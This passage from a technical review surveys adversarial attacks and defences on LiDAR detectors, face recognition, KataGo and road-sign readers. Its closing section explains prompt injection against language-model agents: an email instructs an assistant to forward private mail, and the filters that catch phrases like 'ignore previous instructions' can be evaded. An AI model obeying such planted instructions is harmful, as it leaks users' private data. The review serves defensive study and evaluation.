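2. More code sorted the points within 60 metres into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, seen from above. It calculated eight measurements for each cell, including the greatest height, the average height and the number of points.
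3. A neural network used these measurements to estimate, for each cell, how likely it was to belong to an obstacle and how confident the detection was.
4. Hand-written code kept the cells with an obstacle probability above 0.5, grouped them, and dropped groups with an average confidence of 0.1 or less. It then drew a box around each obstacle and followed it from frame to frame.

Only the third step was learned. To attack it, the team built a device that detected the LiDAR's laser pulse and fired a pulse back after a set delay. A LiDAR calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so the delay determined where the false point appeared. The device could reliably create about 60 points, in a band 8 degrees wide.

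Simply firing the laser did not work. The team replayed false points from earlier experiments, placed them at 100 angles around the car and tried 100 random shapes, but Apollo reported no obstacle. In these experiments and the later ones, the team added the false points to recorded driving data instead of attacking a car on the road.

The team then looked for arrangements that exploited the network. They expressed the hand-designed measurements as a function with gradients, so they could calculate how rotating, moving or stretching the group of points would change the network's scores. Following the gradients from a single starting position often failed to find a good arrangement, so they started the search from many. With 60 points, the attack on Apollo 2.5 created a phantom obstacle just ahead of the car in about 75 per cent of attempts.

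Apollo's engineered features failed to stop the attack and even helped it. The grid keeps only a summary of the heights in each cell, which let Apollo merge reflections from the road surface with the false points. In one case, 20 false points produced an obstacle that appeared to contain 283 points. Cao and colleagues suggest removing the ground reflections first or adding features that preserve more height information.

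Premise 3 also held. When the team replayed the attack in Apollo's simulator, the car's planned speed fell from 43 kilometres per hour to zero within a second. Apollo had rules for overtaking and for driving around a stationary obstacle, but the phantom was too close for them to apply. In another test, a phantom kept the car waiting after the traffic light turned green. The simulator had no model of the car's physics, so these tests show what Apollo would decide but not whether a crash would follow.

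The attack required full knowledge of the detector, and the recordings came from only 30 seconds of driving on local roads in Sunnyvale, California, so the 75 per cent figure is a weak estimate of what an attacker could achieve on other roads.

### Why a few points could look like a car

A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 laser points, so it is surprising that 60 were enough to fake one. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, explain this by what detectors learn from ordinary traffic. Detectors have to recognise distant cars and cars partly hidden behind others, both of which return few points. The detectors the team tested did not check whether a car with few points was actually hidden or far away.

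The team took 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, and moved their points to an open space 5 to 8 metres ahead. Three detectors still reported all of them as cars, and their confidence nearly always changed by less than 10 per cent. Moving distant cars closer had the same result.

An attacker could therefore copy the points of a partly hidden car without knowing anything about the detector. With more than 60 false points, this black-box attack succeeded over 80 per cent of the time against Apollo 5.0 and two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. The team also used the 2019 method to create 20 attacks that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none of them fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN.

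Apollo 5.0 fed six hand-coded feature maps to its network, while PointPillars and PointRCNN learned their features from the points. The copied cars fooled all three systems, but crude laser patterns not designed to look like cars worked much better against Apollo than against the other two. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because Apollo's view from above loses information. Apollo's network was also trained on different data, so the hand-coded features may not explain the whole difference, but they did not visibly protect it.

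### A physical check that worked

Sun and colleagues proposed a hand-designed check called CARLO, which tests whether a reported car blocks laser beams as a solid object should. It uses two ratios:

f = (cells in the box that a beam passed through) / (all cells in the box)

g = (points behind the box) / (all points in the same field of view)

Both f and g should be low for a real car, because few beams get through it. Suppose a real car returns 2,000 points, with 50 points behind it in the same field of view and none in front. Then g is 50/2,050, or about 0.02. If a phantom has 60 points and the road and buildings behind it return 1,500, g is 1,500/1,560, or about 0.96. CARLO calculates g first because it takes only about 5 milliseconds per car, then uses f for the doubtful cases, which takes about 100 milliseconds.

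The team also proposed SVF, a learned defence. One network processes a view of the scene from the LiDAR's position, which makes gaps and hidden objects easier to recognise, and scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. A second network uses these scores and the points to detect cars.

| Defence | Average success of the black-box attack | Success with the most false points tested |
|---|---|---|
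| None | About 80% | More than 95% |
| CARLO, hand-designed | About 5.5% | Below 9.5% |
| SVF, learned | About 2.3% | Below 4.5% |

CARLO made premise 4 false for most of these attacks, and at least 99.5 per cent of the objects it rejected were fake. The learned defence did slightly better, but it slightly reduced ordinary detection accuracy. CARLO's success therefore seems to come more from the physical fact it measures than from being hand-designed.

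A network can still be fooled when it has the right information. The team reproduced two earlier detectors that combined the view from above, or a 3D description, with the LiDAR's own view. The attack succeeded about as often as before because the networks relied mostly on the description that the attack exploited. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success only from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent for PointPillars and from 88.3 to 79.7 per cent for PointRCNN, and it made both worse at detecting hard-to-see cars.

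The evidence that CARLO resists adaptive attacks is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The adaptive attacker tried to shrink the detected box, which would reduce the share of empty space inside it, but could only rotate and move the false points as a group. That barely changes the size of the box. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks might succeed and that CARLO offers no guarantee. CARLO also judges one frame at a time, which *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) tries to improve on by comparing frames.

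### What newer sensors changed

Both Apollo studies are now mainly of historical interest, because attackers' equipment and LiDARs have changed. Sun and colleagues assumed that an attacker could create at most 200 false points. They warned that CARLO could not recognise a phantom made of around 1,500 well-placed points, because it would be physically consistent. Sato and colleagues later built a device that injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, in patterns such as a car or a person, so the attack no longer had to exploit a weakness in the detector.

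Newer LiDARs make such phantoms much harder to create. Many vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when to fire. Others use pulse fingerprinting, accepting only echoes with the right pattern. Neither feature protects completely. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that existing attacks can still succeed more than 35 per cent of the time against industry-grade detectors when the LiDAR randomises its timing.

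Attacks that hide real objects are the more serious threat to newer sensors. An attacker can flood the LiDAR with rapid pulses that drown out the true echoes, without needing to know when the LiDAR fires. In 2023, Sato's team removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars. CARLO would not help against this attack, because it checks only the objects that a detector reports.

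Pulse fingerprinting originally resisted flooding fairly well, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues overcame it with an adaptive attack in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). The fingerprint probably lies in the interval between two pulses, so a faster stream of false pulses is more likely to match it by chance. Firing faster normally overheats the laser, but the team used their knowledge of the LiDAR's scanning pattern to fire in bursts and let the laser cool between them. They could then fire more than 25 times as fast, and they removed over 96 per cent of the points in the targeted area on three commercial LiDARs.

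The team also tested these attacks on a moving vehicle. At 60 kilometres per hour, the original flooding attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance. The adaptive version succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. In a separate test, a car running the open-source driving system Autoware failed to detect an obstacle the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock parked car. This test is much stronger evidence for premise 3 than the Apollo simulation, because the driving software controlled a real vehicle.

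Less is known about how newer detectors compare. In the 2023 study, Sato and colleagues tested three types of detector trained on five datasets and found that changing only the training data could significantly change a detector's robustness.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still lists flooding among the most effective attacks. It tries to recover the scene from the LiDAR's full light signal, because the attack leaves almost no useful information in the finished points. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a sensor that uses random parameters for each shot, so that it can recognise its own echoes even if the attacker knows the design.

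A LiDAR that can recognise its own echoes may still be fooled by mirrors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack in which mirrors redirect the LiDAR's beams, hiding real objects or creating false ones. The returning light comes from the LiDAR itself, so it should carry the correct fingerprint. Comparing the LiDAR with a camera may help, since the camera may not detect the false object. But this defence relies on the two sensors rarely disagreeing when there is no attack. If a camera often misses real obstacles at night, the car cannot safely ignore every obstacle that only the LiDAR detects.

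A hand-designed detector can also accept these false objects. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tested Autoware with Euclidean clustering, which groups nearby points using a fixed distance and has no learned part. The system tracked the phantom in the car's path in 41 of 85 scans, but in only one with a software defence that removed the false points. Replacing the learned detector with a hand-designed one would not have removed the vulnerability, because the false information was already in the sensor data.

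### Fixed rules on learned face features

Face recognition allows a closer comparison between mixed and end-to-end systems. A network trained to classify faces can identify only the people it was trained on. To recognise other people, engineers usually remove the network's last layer and use the output of the layer before it as a description of the face. A fixed rule then compares this description with a stored template for each person.

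Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, tested this design with the VGG Face network and a dataset of 2,622 people. They made each template by averaging the descriptions of up to 50 photographs. One rule accepted a face if the Euclidean distance between its description and the template was small enough. Another used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers. They set both thresholds so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people would wrongly match.

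To impersonate someone, the attacker changed a photograph x so that its learned description m(x) moved towards the target's template t, by reducing

½ · ‖t − m(x)‖²

The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the system classified the photograph as the target person. The researchers stopped it after 500 steps, by which point the changes were usually obvious. They used photographs of twelve people and tried to make the system mistake each one for every other person in the dataset.

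The six attackers who were not in the dataset succeeded 100 per cent of the time against both distance rules and about 98.3 to 98.4 per cent of the time against the end-to-end network. Each attacker failed to impersonate about 41 to 45 people against the network, mostly the same ones. The researchers suspect that the network recognises these people poorly even in ordinary photographs. The altered photographs also generally looked more like the originals when the attacker targeted a distance rule. Rozsa and colleagues concluded that the end-to-end network was more robust, but neither design offered much protection.

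The distance rules were probably easier to fool because they accept any description close enough to the template, even one that no real photograph of that person would produce. The Euclidean threshold was about 630, so if a photograph's description started 1,000 units from the template, the attacker would have to move it only about 370 units closer. The cosine rule accepted any description within about 32 degrees of the template. To fool the complete network, the attacker had to make the target's score higher than everyone else's in the dataset, which is a different and sometimes harder task.

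All four premises held for the distance rules. The attacker could steer the learned description, no preprocessing removed the change, the rule accepted the result, and the system had no separate check for tampering. Premise 2 was easy to satisfy because the researchers altered image files directly, without a camera in between.

The cosine rule was the more accurate of the two at ordinary recognition, but also the easier to attack. Rozsa and colleagues expected their attack to work with stricter thresholds too, though perhaps with more visible changes. They did not test stricter thresholds or systems that transform the learned description again before measuring the distance.

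## Search and memory around a learned component

The face-recognition rules compared one learned description with a template and acted on the result. Other hand-designed procedures use a learned component many times before they act. A Go program evaluates thousands of possible continuations before it plays a move, and a road-sign reader in a car processes one camera frame after another as the sign gets closer. Fooling the network once may therefore not change what the system does, but how much protection repeated use gives depends on whether the network's errors tend to occur together and on which error the attacker wants.

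### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes it as a neural network inside a hand-written tree search. The network's two main outputs are a policy, which gives each legal move a probability of being good, and a value, which estimates who will win. KataGo learned both by playing against itself, starting from random moves.

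The search builds a tree of possible continuations. From the current position, it repeatedly follows the move c with the highest score:

PUCT(c) = V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, and P(c) is the policy's probability for c. N(c) is the number of earlier visits to c, and N is the total for all moves from that position. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, runs the network on it and updates the averages along the path. After a set number of visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has visited most.

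Suppose a position has had 400 visits, so √N is 20. A move with a value of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 299 visits scores 0.60 + 1.1 × 0.5 × 20/300, or about 0.64. A move with a value of 0.55, a probability of 0.02 and one visit scores 0.55 + 0.22, or 0.77, so the search tries it next despite its lower value. An unvisited move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.02, so the search leaves it for later.

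KataGo also has some engineered input features, which mark stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture through an unbroken series of threats (a "ladder"), and areas that stay safe however many moves in a row the opponent plays. When Wu removed these features and two small rules about the end of the game, KataGo took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. The features therefore speed up learning, but the network still has to learn how much each one matters. No feature marks a group that forms a ring, which turned out to be important.

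### A program trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves, so the rules of Go limited the attack in place of a perturbation budget. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal numbers, so the attack falls between white-box and black-box.

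The adversary had a small network and its own tree search. When a program trains against itself, its search can choose the opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own. The adversary was playing a different program, so its search sampled KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against the strongest version, which was given more and more search.

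The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and then to surround and capture the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the team estimates KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still lost to amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo without learning to play Go well.

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The adversary won 82 per cent of games at a million visits per move and 72 per cent at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Each figure comes from only 50 games. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 72 per cent figure is about 58 to 84 per cent, so the difference between the two settings could be chance. At 10 million visits, KataGo ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which tends to weaken its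 play for a given number of visits.

The trained adversary transferred poorly to other programs, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, perhaps because its search still predicted KataGo's replies. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt. The weakness was therefore widespread, even though the trained adversary's particular way of exploiting it transferred poorly.

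### Why search missed the capture

In a typical lost game, KataGo predicted a win with over 99 per cent confidence until shortly before the end. Its estimate often fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. A program that looks thousands of positions ahead should have detected the threat earlier.

To detect that a move is a mistake, the search has to spend visits on the refutation, the line of play that punishes the move, and evaluate it correctly. A mistaken network interferes with both. If the policy gives the opponent's best replies low probabilities, the search rarely tries them. If the value output still predicts a win for KataGo after those replies, that evaluation doesn't lead the search to explore them further.

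Wu notes that when all moves have the same value, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Suppose the value output wrongly shows KataGo winning at every step towards the capture, and each move in that line has a probability of 0.1. Then only a tenth of the visits continue at each step. With 4,096 visits, about four reach the third move and probably none reaches the fourth. With 10 million visits, about one reaches the seventh. In this example, roughly 2,400 times as many visits extend the search by only three or four moves.

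Even a visit that reaches the capture changes V little at first, because V is an average. If 99 positions have a value of 0.99 and one has a value of zero, the average is still 0.98. The search then visits the line more often because the line is good for the opponent, but it may run out of visits before the average falls far enough to change KataGo's move.

In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) prove that this kind of search can do very badly on an artificial problem. At each of D steps, a program can stop or continue. Stopping at the first step scores 1 − 1/D, each later stop scores less, and continuing to the end scores 1. With 20 steps, the first stop scores 0.95 and the next 0.90, so the early results make continuing look like a mistake. Orseau and Munos derive a minimum number of trials before an AlphaGo-style search first reaches the end.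 With the constants in their example, the formula gives 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. (They print 2²⁰⁴⁸, which does not follow from the formula.) The problem has only 21 possible paths, and even an exhaustive search of a full tree with two choices at each of 20 steps would take about a million trials.

The proof gives both choices equal probability and uses the true rewards, so only the arrangement of the rewards misleads the search. It therefore shows that this way of dividing visits can fail without a network's mistake, but not that this is why it failed in KataGo's games. Coquelin and Munos's *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007) had already analysed UCT, an older search method of the same family, and found that it eventually visits every position, though the delay can be enormous. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such worst-case results do not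 explain why UCT works well in Go with a limited number of visits.

More direct evidence suggests that the vulnerability begins in KataGo's network. Without search, the network lost all 1,000 games to the adversary. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's internal values were fairly similar up to its 25th layer, then diverged strongly in a few places in the 26th. A later version of the network, trained on ring positions, differed from the old one in the same places.

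Search can correct the network's error in one position by evaluating many others, but most of those positions contain the same ring. If the network misjudges one of them, it will probably misjudge the others too. This satisfies the third premise of the earlier argument, that the combining rule acts on the learned part's error.

### Defences and the adversaries that beat them

Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had trained a simpler adversary that won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team fixed this with a hand-written rule that let KataGo pass only when all its legal moves were inside completely safe territory. The simple adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

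The rule also created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass. The rule did not allow this, so KataGo had to make the losing move. In one example, ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the version with the rule loses by 25.5. The team discovered this when another adversary learned to set up such positions. It beat KataGo with the rule but lost to KataGo without it.

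*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to change the network itself. KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of the training games from hand-written ring positions. This worked well against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024.

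The second defence, iterated adversarial training, ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained partly on games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. For the third defence, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its description of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large groups.

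| Defence | New adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
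| Nine rounds of iterated training | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 4 per cent figure alone makes the defence look stronger than it was, because another adversary, with more training, won 42 per cent of games against the same network even though the network used 16 times as much search. Iterated training did make attacks harder, since the original adversary had beaten undefended KataGo 97 per cent of the time at 4,096 visits. By the last round, the network also lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But it had not learned a general way to judge rings, and each new adversary found a variation in the ring's size or in the stones inside it that makes little difference to a human player.

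In the gift attack, which involves no ring, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions prevents it from recapturing. KataGo has an engineered input feature that marks moves this rule forbids, but the feature describes only the current board, and the recapture becomes illegal two moves later. A short search should reveal the problem, which may be why this attack weakened faster than the ring attacks as KataGo searched more.

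The transformer result shows that this weakness isn't limited to programs with convolutional networks. It is weaker evidence about which design is more robust, because the transformer played less well and reached top human level only with 32,768 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots. This is plausible, but they tested only programs trained by self-play, so they had no comparison. Their newest target was the May 2024 network, so the figures may not apply to later versions of KataGo.

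### Attacks on road-sign readers in real cars

Many new cars use a camera and a neural network to read road signs and show them to the driver. Researchers have designed stickers that prevent such networks from detecting a sign, but earlier studies tested them mainly on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three of these hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four car models from 2023 and 2024.

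The team did not know how the cars' software worked, so they used transfer attacks. They computed stickers against two public detection models and put the stickers on a stop sign and a 25-mile-per-hour speed limit sign on the roof of a parking structure. Then they drove each car past at 5 miles per hour. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits and one could read both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two models, that made 30 combinations, and the team tried each one three times.

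In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car, the attack worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported for transfer attacks in the original papers. One of the two successes came from RP2, whose paper had reported a rate of only 18.9 per cent. FTE failed against every car, despite a reported rate of 89.8 per cent.

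The two averages measure different things. The original papers mostly counted the share of camera frames in which a model missed the sign, whereas the team counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Three failures are also weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight. The team estimates that the results represent at least 33.2 per cent of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

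### How long the cars remember a sign

To investigate the low success rate, the team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. When they drove on, three of the four cars behaved as though the sign were still there. These cars displayed a stop sign until they had passed its location, and displayed a speed limit once they had passed the sign's location, as they normally do with a new limit. The fourth car did not retain the sign in any trial.

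The team calls this spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically drops an object within three seconds. These cars seem to keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, however long that takes. The researchers inferred this rule from the cars' behaviour because the manufacturers have not published the code. The rule makes sense for driving, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry briefly blocks the camera's view of it.

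Memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose the car has n chances to detect a sign as it approaches. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed at every one, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. If the attack succeeds with probability p each time, and the chances are independent, the probability of hiding the sign is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

To make the car report a sign that is not there, the attacker has to succeed only once. The attack fails at all n chances with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

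1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 20 chances, an attack that has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign each time will hide it all 20 times with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. An attack that has only a 10 per cent chance of creating a false sign each time will create at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. To succeed half the time, the attacker would need a success rate per chance of about 97 per cent to hide a sign, but only about 3 per cent to create one.

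### How many chances the car gets

The team estimates n from the distance d over which the car can detect the sign, its speed v, and the time t it needs to detect and memorise it:

n = d / (v · t)

The attack's success usually varies with distance, so they divide the approach into k equal stretches, measure the success rate fᵢ in each, and calculate the overall chance of hiding the sign as

f₁^(n/k) × f₂^(n/k) × … × fₖ^(n/k)

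Against a system with memory, attacks that work steadily do better than attacks that work well only at some distances. In a white-box test on an academic model, the RP2 attack hid a stop sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. When memory was taken into account, the calculated success rate fell from an average across all distances of 56.8 per cent to 6.6 per cent for RP2, from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent for the FTE attack, and from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent for the SIB attack.

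The researchers also calculated results for a version of SIB that creates a false stop sign. In the white-box test, its success rate per frame was about a third of the hiding version's. With memory, however, the false sign succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.1 per cent for hiding. For transfer attacks, the figures were 64.2 and 12.4 per cent. These numbers are predictions from academic models, because the researchers did not test false signs on the cars.

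The predictions depend heavily on t, and the team knows only that t is at most one second. For a car travelling at 30 miles per hour with a detection range of 30 metres, n is about 2 if t is one second, and an attack with p = 0.9 would hide the sign about 79 per cent of the time. If t is a twentieth of a second, n is about 45 and the same attack would hide the sign less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers averaged over this range of t and over three speeds, so a single figure such as 6.6 per cent can combine very different outcomes.

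Speed matters for the same reason. A car moving at 5 miles per hour gets six times as many chances to detect a sign as one moving at 30. If memory matters as much as the team suggests, the rooftop tests made signs unusually hard to hide, and the same stickers might work more often at normal speeds.

The chances are also probably not independent, because consecutive camera frames show nearly the same scene. Suppose a sticker works at every chance on 80 per cent of approaches, but with only 50 per cent probability at each chance on the other 20 per cent, perhaps because of glare. Its average success per chance is still 90 per cent, but it would hide the sign on about 80 per cent of approaches instead of 12 per cent. Correlated errors help false signs less, because some approaches may produce no false detection. If every frame gave the same result, n would not matter, and both attacks would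 succeed with probability p, as they would against a reader without memory. KataGo's search had a similar problem, because repeating an evaluation helps little if the error repeats too.

### Whether memory explains the failures

The researchers suggest that memory may be one major reason for the low success rate, and their calculations are consistent with this. For transfer attacks between academic models, they measured an average success rate of 39.1 per cent per frame and calculated that memory would reduce it to 12.6 per cent, which is much closer to the 6.67 per cent they observed on the cars.

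The results for individual cars support the explanation less well. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while 2 of 24 combinations succeeded across the cars with memory. The only car that the stickers fooled had memory. These numbers are too small to suggest that memory makes hiding a stop sign easier, but something other than memory must have protected the car without it.

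The simplest alternative explanation is that the cars' networks differed from the public models in ways that made the stickers less effective. The manufacturers may have used other training data, or tuned detection differently for each sign. The researchers cannot separate these causes without access to the software. They rule out maps as the reason the hiding attacks failed, because no map would have listed temporary signs on a parking roof.

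The two successful attacks also show that memory offers no protection when there is never a correct detection to remember. At 5 miles per hour, the car took about 20 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign. To hide the sign on all three runs, the stickers must have prevented detection almost continuously.

### The same rule helps one attacker and hinders another

Memory makes the car miss fewer signs but detect more false ones, whether or not anyone is attacking it. The earlier security system, in which either of two checks can block an input, has the same trade-off.

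A designer might look for a compromise by making the car remember a sign only after, for example, at least 3 detections in 20 chances. The false sign that appears 10 per cent of the time at each chance then succeeds on about 32 per cent of approaches instead of 88 per cent. But the attack that hides a real sign 90 per cent of the time succeeds on about 68 per cent of approaches instead of 12 per cent.

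One figure improves by exactly as much as the other worsens, and this would be true for any number of detections. In both attacks, the network reports a sign a random tenth of the time. A rule that receives only those reports cannot tell a real sign under a sticker from a poster that occasionally looks like a sign. It can only reduce one error by increasing the other, and the better choice may differ between a display that reminds the driver and a system that brakes on its own. To reduce both errors, the designer would have to improve the network or add evidence from another source, such as a map of known signs.

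Some attacks change one sign into another, such as by making a limit of 25 look like 45. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work while the sign is still far away. If new readings replace old ones, a speed limit attack has to work in the last few metres, where the camera sees the sign most clearly. The researchers did not test which rule the cars follow.

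## Guard rails around language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a learned model chooses actions and hand-written code carries them out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The code sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one for reading email and one for sending it. The model replies with an answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Because the model can only request an action, the code can refuse to carry it out.

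Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her recent emails about Project X and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails comes from a stranger and tells the assistant to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it requests a call to the email tool, and the surrounding code sends private mail to the stranger. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no direct access to the assistant and instead plants instructions in content it will read.

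The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of a database command before adding the user's text, so the text can never become part of the command. This works because database languages have a grammar that separates commands from data, which natural language lacks. Models also learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that designers must enforce the separation between commands and data outside the model.

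### Five layers of protection

The first layer of a deployed agent is often a pattern filter, which searches incoming text for fixed phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It is deterministic and fast, but an attacker can evade it by rewording or hiding the phrase. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers on attacks and found that 27 described attacks designed to make the injected text hard to notice.

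The second layer is a learned classifier. Uber's *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the company uses in production. A language model checks each customer's message before it reaches Uber's agent, and each reply before it reaches the customer. The checking model works from a written description of what the agent should and should not handle. This description resembles hand-written rules, but a learned model decides how it applies to each message, so the guard rail is learned.

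Uber needed a check that took less than 100 milliseconds. The model it chose took 95 milliseconds at the median and approved at least 99 per cent of legitimate requests, but it also approved 15 per cent of the hostile requests in one test set. A slower model approved only 7 per cent of them but took 150 milliseconds. Accuracy also depended on whether the check used a list of forbidden requests or a list of permitted ones. In a separate benchmark, a check using a forbidden list caught 87.2 per cent of attacks but only 14.5 per cent of harmless requests outside the agent's job. A check using a permitted list, refined after a first round of errors, caught at least 93 per cent of both.

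Uber's guard rail would do little to stop the attack in the stranger's email. Pal and colleagues designed it for customers who attack the agent directly, and did not evaluate it against indirect injection. It checks the opening request and the final reply, which could both look harmless, but does not inspect the tool call that forwards the private mail.

The third layer, also learned, is the model's training to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, in tests with adaptive attacks on programming agents. Attackers succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. A stranger could make a hundred attempts by email for almost no money. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99 per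 cent of the time, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others.

How well a learned or prompt-based guard rail stops a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to its strength. Narisetty and colleagues describe an October 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. According to their summary, adaptive attacks beat two prompt-based defences more than 95 per cent of the time.

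Permission rules on tools form the fourth layer. They are deterministic, so no text in an email can change them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, can use read-only tools freely but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. But a rule based only on the type of tool cannot distinguish a wanted email from an unwanted one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. In the Project X example, the user has asked for an email, so a ban on sending would stop both the attack and the task.

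The last layer is a person, who might notice the unfamiliar address and refuse. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users who see frequent requests start to approve them without reading them. Extra layers also help less when one attack can get past several of them.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, from text filters to checks on actions, and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Text filters were efficient but gave no robust guarantee. Checks on actions could enforce strict limits, but they often cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so readily that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

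### Keeping the plan away from the emails

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design meant to keep an agent safe even when a model follows the hostile instructions. CaMeL consists of two language models and an interpreter, which is a hand-written program that carries out a plan (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). They would handle the Project X request as follows.

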